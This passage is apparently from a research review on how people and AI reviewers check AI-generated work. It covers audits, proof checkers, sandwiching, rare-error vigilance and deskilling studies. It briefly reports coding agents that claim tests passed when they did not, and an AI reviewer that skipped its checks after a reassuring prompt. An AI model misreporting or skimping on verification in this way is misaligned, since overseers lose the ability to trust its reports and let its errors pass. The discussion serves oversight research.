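*Counting the Bandages* tests this on AI reviewers. In October 2026, Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review briefs that each contained nine financial figures for three companies. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking every figure took nine lookups. Its prompt listed 3 minutes for each lookup and 10 hours lost for each error that escaped review. Checking all nine figures would therefore take 27 minutes, which is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

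In the main comparison, 12 of the 40 drafts (30%) contained a planted error. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked every draft and no wrong figure got through. When the prompt put the rate at 3%, the reviewer made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and nine of the 12 faulty drafts went out with a wrong figure, which is 22.5% of all the briefs.

The reviewer missed these errors only because it checked less. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected it. Telling it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. Lijo cites other research in which removing misleading information from a code reviewer's instructions restored its ability to find faults, while warning it about the information did not. A developer who uses an AI reviewer should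 therefore probably require a minimum number of checks and avoid reassuring the reviewer about the drafter.

The experiment tested only one model on one kind of task. The prompt stated the costs, so the reviewer was partly just doing the arithmetic it had been given. The 540 short sessions were enough to detect only large effects, and the planted errors may have been easier to find than natural ones. The result doesn't show how people would behave.

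A reviewer can also be a waste of money. Claude Haiku 5.5 made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. Having Haiku write and Sonnet review cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the brief alone, and neither setup produced errors. A second model may also share the first one's weaknesses, even if it checks carefully.

### Automatic tests and proof checkers

An automatic test doesn't depend on how much a reviewer trusts the author. For Ruth's brief, a short program could compare all 20 figures with the official tables every time. It would catch a misplaced decimal point but not a figure copied correctly from the wrong series, unless someone had thought to test for that. Code can likewise pass every test and still fail on a case the tests leave out. Who runs the tests also matters, because coding agents sometimes report that a test has passed when it hasn't.

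A proof checker such as Lean checks that each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the axioms and earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step fails. A model can produce a thousand wrong proofs before a right one without a reader having to find any of the mistakes.

Several AI-written proofs in 2026 were useful in this way. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that in November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, both with versions for Lean. The theorem is that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers, grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid.

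People must still check that the formal statement means what they intended. Suppose someone wants a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but their formal definition of "prime" accidentally includes every odd number. The statement is then easy to prove, because any even number is the sum of two odd ones, and the checker will correctly accept a proof that isn't about primes. Readers therefore need to check the definitions, the final statement and any extra assumptions. This takes expertise, but it is usually far less work than checking a long argument line by line.

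Another limit of a proof checker is that it verifies only the logic. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that a committee of outside experts accepted OpenAI's computer-checked proof but objected that the earlier human work behind it had not received proper credit.

Most work has no such checker, because nobody can write down in Lean what makes a patient's treatment right or a client's brief useful. But parts of a task often have an exact answer, and testing those parts automatically leaves people more time to check the rest.

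### Measuring what each option adds

Researchers should test each option by randomly assigning people to work with or without it on the same model outputs, then comparing *q0* and *q1* separately, along with minutes spent and errors that go uncaught.

As an illustration, suppose a highlighting tool goes over 1,000 figures, of which 100 are wrong, and flags 70 of the wrong ones.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
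|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures corrected | 40 of 100 | 66 of 100 |
| Of these, among the 70 the tool flags | 28 | 63 |
| Of these, among the 30 it misses | 12 | 3 |
| Right figures spoiled | 9 of 900 | 18 of 900 |
| Wrong figures in the finished work | 69 | 52 |

The tool raises *q0* from 40% to 66% and lowers *q1* from 99% to 98%. It leaves 17 fewer wrong figures overall, but people now catch only 10% of the errors it doesn't flag, down from 40%. If the tool later misses more errors, the work could become worse than without it. If reading the highlights adds 340 minutes, the tool is worth using only when avoiding an error is worth more than 20 minutes.

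When an AI decides some cases by itself, the audit has to include cases that no person saw. Otherwise the results leave out the AI's confident mistakes. Model-alone accuracy should include the effect of any automatic reviewers and tests. If a model is right 90% of the time and a reviewer fixes three-quarters of its errors without making any correct answers wrong, their combined model-alone accuracy is 97.5%. The user's *q0* then needs measuring again, because the remaining errors are the ones the reviewer missed, and they may be harder for people to spot too. Lijo recommends reporting the cost of running the models in money, separately from people's time.

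### When to stop reviewing

An employer who wants to stop reviewing a model's work needs evidence that its errors are rare enough. If the true error rate is *t*, the chance that *k* randomly chosen drafts are all free of errors is (1 − *t*)^*k*. Once this chance falls below 5%, a clean audit is good evidence that the rate is lower than *t*. That takes about 3/*t* drafts:

| Tolerable error rate | Clean audits needed |
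|---|---|
| 5% | about 60 |
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |

Lijo's 140 clean briefs put Haiku's error rate below 2.1%. Given the costs in the prompt, checking was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%, so the review could have stopped after about 67 clean briefs.

The rule requires every audited draft to be free of errors. A single error raises the number of audits needed for a 1% limit from about 300 to about 470. A model also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One that is wrong in 0.5% of drafts has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 audits without an error, and one that is wrong in 0.1% has a 74% chance.

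The auditors have to find every error. If they miss half, the employer needs about 600 clean audits to support a 1% limit. The result also covers only the model version and the kind of task in the sample. Thirty briefs on each of ten topics don't show that the error rate is below 1% for each topic. It would be sensible for an employer that drops full review to keep auditing a small random sample and to start again when the model changes.

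### Work that nobody available can judge

An audit needs someone who can recognise errors, and for some work no such person is available. Researchers can still test methods of checking on tasks where experts know the answers but the test users don't. AI safety researchers call this *sandwiching*, because the model's ability lies between the users' and the experts'.

For example, researchers could give people without medical training a set of cases on which specialists agree. The participants would use a model with different kinds of help, such as quoted evidence or a second model's criticism, and would have no contact with the specialists. Researchers could use the specialists' answers to measure how much each kind of help raised *q0* and whether it lowered *q1*. If one kind of help worked well, the specialists could use it on cases they can't judge alone.

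In the study by Jain and colleagues, which has much of this design, online workers judged sentences that better raters had also labelled. The study also gives a reason for caution about generalising results, because even on the same kind of task, quoted evidence helped raters before they had practised but not afterwards. The experiments by Jones and colleagues support the same caution, since conversation helped students judge an AI's answer only when they already knew something about the question.

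An expert facing a question nobody has answered may also be in a different position from a beginner facing a question experts can answer. The beginner can often find the expert's answer in a textbook, and an assistant can quote it. For an open question, there may be nothing reliable to quote, and a model's errors may be more convincing because no one has worked out what a right answer looks like.

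The experts' answers can also be wrong, which matters more as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the official label, and found that the label was wrong or ambiguous in 12. When the model is right and the label is wrong, a user who accepts the model's answer will be counted as missing an error.

Researchers can partly test whether help that works for less expert users would also work for specialists. They could try the same kind of help with members of the public, medical students and junior doctors, all on cases that specialists can judge. If it raises *q0* about equally in every group, it is more likely to work for specialists too. If it works only for the junior doctors, it probably depends on knowledge that nobody has about the hardest cases. Researchers could also use questions whose answers will become known later, such as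 how a patient's illness develops. Users and experts would then both have to judge the model's answer without knowing the truth, and researchers could later check who was right.

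## How a result changes with better models and with changing user skill

A trial measures how one group of people works with one model. When a newer model replaces it, developers can find the new *a* quickly by running the model alone, but they need to test it with people to find the new *q0* and *q1*. These two values may have changed, because they depend on the kinds of errors the model makes and how well users can judge them.

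Suppose a model answers 80% of tasks correctly and its users leave 98% of those correct answers unchanged. The next model answers 90% of tasks correctly.

| Share of the old model's errors that users corrected | Final accuracy with the old model | With the new model, if users correct the same share | With the new model, if they correct only 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88.4% | 93.2% | 90.2% |
| 90% | 96.4% | 97.2% | 90.2% |

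If *q0* falls to 20%, the first group still does slightly better with the new model, but the second group's accuracy drops by 6 points. The more a system's usefulness depended on users correcting its mistakes, the riskier it is to assume that the result will hold for the next model.

We might expect *q0* to fall as models improve, because the remaining errors may be harder to see, more like the user's own, or so rare that people stop noticing them.

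Researchers can update a result for a new model without repeating the whole trial. They can run the model on the old tasks, then show a sample of its right and wrong answers to people like the original participants.

### Errors that are harder to see

People catch fewer small errors than large ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had changed some of the ratings. They caught 55% of the ratings that were off by four points, 41% of those off by three, and 29% of those off by two. If a new model's errors were half the size, the same experts might catch about half as many. Smaller errors often do less harm, but not always. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people reviewing an AI agent's steps missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made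 them more confident but not meaningfully more accurate.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) provides the most direct evidence of how results change with the model. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, either without AI or with one of 13 language models. Experts graded the work out of 7. On analysis and writing tasks, people without AI averaged 3.52.

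| | Model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | about 3.3 to 3.7 | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models | about 5 to 6 | about 4.3 |

People improved the weaker models' work by as much as one point, but when they used the strongest models, they finished with worse work than those models produced alone. A trial of a single model would therefore have shown people adding value or removing it, depending on how strong the model was. Each year of model progress still cut the time per task by about 8%.

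Merali concludes that people actively degraded the strongest models' work. That may be partly right, but the published comparison doesn't show what each model gave its user. Someone who asked for help with one paragraph never received the complete answer that scored 6, so couldn't have degraded it. Some of the loss may come from how people asked, as in *ChatBench*. Indifference is an unlikely cause, since a grade of 5 or more doubled a participant's pay.

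### When the person and the AI share evidence

A better model may also make mistakes that its users would have made themselves. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, by Dingwen Kong, Liang Lyu and colleagues, models how a person combines their own evidence with an AI's to answer a yes-or-no question.

In the model, evidence consists of separate clues, and the person and the AI each have some of them. Each adds up its clues into a score, the logarithm of the odds that the answer is yes. A positive score means yes is more likely than no. The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

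A person who neglects this overlap treats the AI as an independent witness and decides by the sign of

own score + β × AI's score

where β is their trust in the AI, and 1 means giving its score full weight. They count every shared clue twice, like someone who hears the same rumour from two friends and doesn't realise that both read it in the same newspaper.

Let τ be the strength of each side's evidence, so that each alone is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the share of the standard bell curve below a given point. The AI's advice makes the person less accurate than they would be alone when two conditions hold:

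λ > 1 − β/2

τ of the AI < τ of the person × (β + 2λ − 2)/β

At full trust, the first condition means the person already has more than half of the AI's clues. If the person has 90% of those clues, the second condition means the AI's evidence is less than 80% as strong as the person's.

In this region, a more capable AI can make the team less accurate. The table applies the formulas to a person who is right 80% of the time when working alone, with full trust and 90% overlap.

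| AI alone | Person with the AI |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80.0% |
| 67% | 79.0% |
| 77% | 80.0% |
| 80% | 80.6% |

Improving the AI from a coin flip to 67% accuracy lowers the team's accuracy by a point, because the AI provides more information but nearly all of it repeats what the person already knew. The loss is small, and the formulas imply that an improvement can cause such a loss only while the AI's evidence is less than half as strong as the person's. This result is therefore not a reason to expect people to do worse with models that already outperform them.

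In the model, if a person and an AI share any clues and the person ignores that overlap, an AI that keeps improving eventually does better alone than with that person. Its errors also become more like the person's, because a stronger AI fails mainly when the clues are unusually misleading, and some of those clues mislead the person too. Suppose someone is right 80% of the time alone and already has a fifth of the AI's clues. By the same formulas, this person working alone would be right on 72% of the tasks that an 80% accurate AI gets wrong, but only 52% of the tasks that a 95% accurate AI gets wrong.

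### A quarter of the rational weight

Kong and colleagues used *ChatBench* to estimate how people weigh an AI's evidence. In the 2,199 cases they used, a person first answered alone and the AI then recommended a definite answer. Accuracy rose from 61.2% alone to 82.4% with AI. But people gave the AI's evidence only 28.5% of the weight that a perfectly rational person would have given it (plausible range 25% to 32%).

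People can gain a lot from the AI while giving it so little weight because they are often unsure of their own answer. If an AI is 95% likely to be right and there is no overlap, its advice at 28.5% of full weight still changes the mind of anyone less than about 70% confident. Giving it too little weight hurts only people who are wrong and more confident than that.

How much people's accuracy improved with AI depended mostly on the model. People with GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, below the 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. People with Llama-3.1-8b were right 79.5% of the time, about the same as Llama alone. People treated the two models' evidence much the same way, and differences in capability explained about 93% of the gap between the two improvements. This is some evidence that a result can carry over between models, at least on multiple-choice questions.

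The figure of a quarter may exaggerate how irrational people were. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often it got each question right in up to 50 attempts. A user sees one conversation, so they can't know that the AI would get one question right 95% of the time and another only 60% of the time. Someone who gave both answers the same moderate weight would seem to distrust the AI, even though they lacked the information to do better.

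The researchers also simulated a rule that weighs the person's confidence against the AI's record on each question. With GPT-4o, it would have raised accuracy by 2.6 points, mainly by following the AI in 92% of disagreements instead of 70%. With Llama, it would have lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, probably because people could sometimes see errors in the weaker model's reasoning, which the rule did not take into account.

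Nothing in the data suggests that a better AI makes people less accurate. At this level of trust, the overlap between the AI's evidence and the user's would have to exceed about 86% for the AI's advice to do harm, but it was estimated at 13% for Llama and 7% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's lower estimate also suggests that stronger models don't necessarily have more evidence in common with users. Because the overlap was so small, the study could not precisely measure how well people allow for it.

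### Rare errors and vigilance

People can miss rare errors because they check less carefully, or because they check carefully and still don't see them. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model how people reduce their attention. In their model, a worker divides limited time among projects and gives each one less attention as the AI improves. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, total output always rises as the AI improves. A worker who overestimates the AI can reduce their effort so much that, over some range, output falls as the AI improves. Underestimating the AI only slows the gains. The paper is purely mathematical, so it doesn't show how often workers overestimate or underestimate AI.

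As models improve, employers can't easily keep people checking by paying for accuracy. If a model is wrong 20% of the time, a checker who catches 60% of its errors raises accuracy by 12 points over one who catches none. If it is wrong 1% of the time, catching the same share raises accuracy by only 0.6 points, so the employer would have to pay 20 times as much per point to give the checker the same reward. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that under any scheme that pays only for observed accuracy, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

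The second problem is that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as research on visual search shows. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and others in which people looked for a target among other objects. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Experts are affected too. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that clinicians missed cancers in a set of mammograms where 1% of cases had cancer, though clinicians found the same cancers when half the cases did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect stubborn and notes that drivers are also less likely to notice road hazards when hazards become rare.

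Adding more reviewers may not help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes a field experiment with people labelling medical images, in which combining several people's judgements usually reduced misses. But in one condition where only 10% of the images were positive, individuals missed more than half of the positive images. Because a majority vote helps only if most voters are right, combining more judgements raised the miss rate.

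People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, but this does not cancel the benefit of having fewer errors. If people missed AI errors at the rates in Wolfe's experiment, cutting a model's error rate from 10% to 1% would lower *q0*, the share of errors users catch, from 84% to 70%. The share of tasks with an escaped error would still fall from 1.6% to 0.3%. Lijo's model assumes that people deliberately check less as errors become rarer, so a better AI may not reduce escaped errors at all.

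Nobody seems to have tested the effect directly on people checking current AI models' output. Anthis and colleagues varied how often an AI failed, but measured what people would pay to use it. *Counting the Bandages* varied the error rate only for AI reviewers. Beck and colleagues varied only the first three figures, after which everyone saw the same mix of right and wrong ones. The effect could be weaker for a task like Ruth's, where someone who looks up a figure has a definite number to compare it with. An experiment could test the effect by giving people the same wrong outputs mixed with either many or few right ones, and recording whether they opened the source and whether they caught the error.

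### Learning to diagnose cancer with AI

A trial's result can also go out of date because its users change. In Berger and colleagues' model of advice-taking, *q0* is proportional to the person's unaided accuracy, so if that accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, *q0* falls from 56% to 48%. Unaided skill is therefore a useful, though indirect, measure of the ability to catch errors.

*Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments in which medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from scans. In the first, each novice had an AI's predictions during training, during the practice cases that followed, during both, or during neither.

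| AI available during | Accuracy in practice | Change in the share of cancers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68% | |
| Training only | 71% | −5 points |
| Practice only | 75% | −9 points |
| Both | 81% | +5 points |

(The two 5-point changes fall short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.)

Novices who had AI in only one phase became more accurate because they raised fewer false alarms, but they also caught fewer of the cancers, which accuracy alone would not have shown. Only novices who had AI in both phases seemed to improve on both counts, reaching the lower end of the 78% to 93% range that the researchers estimated for experienced radiologists.

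Training with AI made novices more willing to follow its good advice, but the experiment detected no effect on their ability to reject its errors. When the AI was right, novices who had it only in practice went against it 23% of the time, compared with 16% for those who had also trained with it. When it was wrong, the figures were 67% and 65%, respectively.

In the second experiment, one group had AI for the first 15 of 30 practice cases, and nobody had it for the last 15. On those last cases, that group was 10 percentage points more accurate than the group that never had AI. Another group, which had trained with the AI's probability estimates but without its list of the features behind them, scored 82% unaided, 5 points above the group without AI.

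Users who learn from the same AI might all pick up its blind spots, which would make second opinions less useful. He and colleagues tested this by simulating panels in which a third novice breaks any tie between two others. For the first experiment, they compared the panels' accuracy with what it would have been if their members' errors were unrelated. The shortfall was 0.06 on the researchers' scale without AI, 0.02 with AI during practice, and 0.07 with AI during training alone, so how novices use the AI seems to matter.

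The experiments covered a limited period and one AI system. That system gave novices a prediction to weigh against the scan, whereas a chatbot can produce the finished work, leaving the user nothing to practise.

### Skill after AI does the work

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned software engineers to learn an unfamiliar code library with or without AI. According to Anthropic, those with AI were not significantly faster and averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. The gap was largest on debugging questions. Debugging is the skill a programmer most needs to catch an AI's mistakes, so this result is the clearest sign in these trials that using AI could lower *q0*.

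Students show a similar pattern. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students with AI scored 89% on programming tasks, compared with 69% for 26 students without it. On a quiz about the work two days later, the students who had used AI scored 39% and the others scored 52%. The students without AI had spent almost twice as long on one task, so some of the difference in quiz scores may come from their extra practice.

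In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues gave people fraction problems, with or without GPT-5, and then took the AI away without warning. Those who had used AI solved 57% of the last three problems, and the others solved 74%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the earlier problems, which removed weak participants mainly from the group without AI. They fixed this in a second experiment with 585 people, and the gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% and the other group 77%.

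In that experiment, people who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in motivation. Sessions lasted about 15 minutes and nobody was paid for right answers, so annoyance at losing the AI may explain some of the drop.

Other experiments found little harm, or a benefit:

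- In a logic-puzzle study, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people with cheap access to AI improved by 1.32 points and people without AI by 1.95, but the evidence for a difference was weak.
- In an experiment by Fan and others, which *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes, ChatGPT improved 117 participants' essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned.
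- In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who could use AI while learning did better on a later test without it, by about a quarter of the typical spread in scores. A smaller gain remained a week later. More of them broke the test's rules, but a gain remained after the researchers excluded rule-breakers.

The design of the tool may explain some of the disagreement. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) cites a trial in which 77% of people who had used unrestricted AI later failed to maintain their code without AI, compared with 39% of those whose AI gave structured guidance. Both groups had been equally productive while building the code, so measuring productivity alone would not have revealed this difference in skill.

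Checking claims more accurately with AI's help doesn't necessarily make people better at checking them alone. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which people judged claims over several sessions. They were more accurate with AI's help, but their accuracy before receiving it did not detectably improve from one session to the next.

### Experienced doctors after AI

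Most of these experiments tested learners. Evidence on whether established experts lose skill comes mainly from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on the screen. A Polish study reported that after clinics introduced AI, their experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published objections: the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and two related measures of detection did not fall significantly.

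*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used an AI system. It measured the share of procedures in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
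| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount while using AI, and neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. For the experienced doctors, the uncertainty range includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the trial is evidence against a loss as large as the Polish one but doesn't rule out a somewhat smaller loss. The trial had no group that worked without AI throughout, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase.

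Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI later did better without it, but the study compared only six doctors and used past records.

People seem to lose skill when AI does a task for them and to keep or gain it when they still have to do the task themselves. This reading is tentative because the experiments also differ in subject, length and participants. None of the experiments measured how many of a chatbot's errors the same people caught before and after months of using it.

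### Cheaper work and expensive checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking will increasingly limit how useful AI is, because the cost of producing work falls much faster than the cost of verifying it. In simplified form, their two costs are

cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ expert's experience

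Doubling the computing power halves the cost of doing a task with AI but doesn't change the cost of checking the result. AI can therefore do more and more tasks that nobody can afford to check. Companies still have a reason to use AI for these tasks, because they keep the savings while other people bear some of the harm from errors.

The number of people who can check AI's work may also shrink. People become experts by doing routine work, and AI takes over that work first, so fewer juniors become experts. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". They also doubt that AI can fill the gap by checking other AI, since both may have the same blind spots.

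In GDPval, experts took far longer to review GPT-5's drafts than the model took to produce them. This fits the argument that checking time falls more slowly than production time as models improve, but it compares the two at only one point. To test the argument, researchers would need to measure how long people take to check work on the same tasks, to the same standard, across successive models, and see whether that time falls as fast as production time.

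Some kinds of checking have already become much faster and cheaper. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test on 200 radiology reports with planted errors, such as omissions and left-right mix-ups. GPT-4 caught 82.7% of the errors, senior radiologists 89.3%, and less senior doctors 80.0%. GPT-4 took 3.5 seconds and cost $0.03 per report, while the fastest human reader took 25.1 seconds and cost $0.42. Checking a report for slips is much easier than checking whether the diagnosis is right, so this result counts against the argument only for simpler errors. Proof checkers are a stronger counterexample, because they verify work that would take experts months to read.

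Catalini and colleagues define verification in a way that partly protects their argument from such examples. Once a machine can do a check, such as running a test on code, they count it as production instead. What remains is hard to verify almost by definition. Their testable claim is that this remainder grows as a share of valuable work. They offer a theory of why it would, but don't measure whether it does.

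The missing junior loop is easier to test. The programming trials support it, but the cancer-diagnosis experiments are evidence against it, since novices who had learned with AI did better when working unaided. Catalini and colleagues expect practice on simulated tasks to replace some of the lost experience. A proper test would spend years following juniors who learn with AI and juniors who learn without it, and compare how many errors each group catches. Recruiting juniors to learn without AI will be hard if people keep refusing to work without it.
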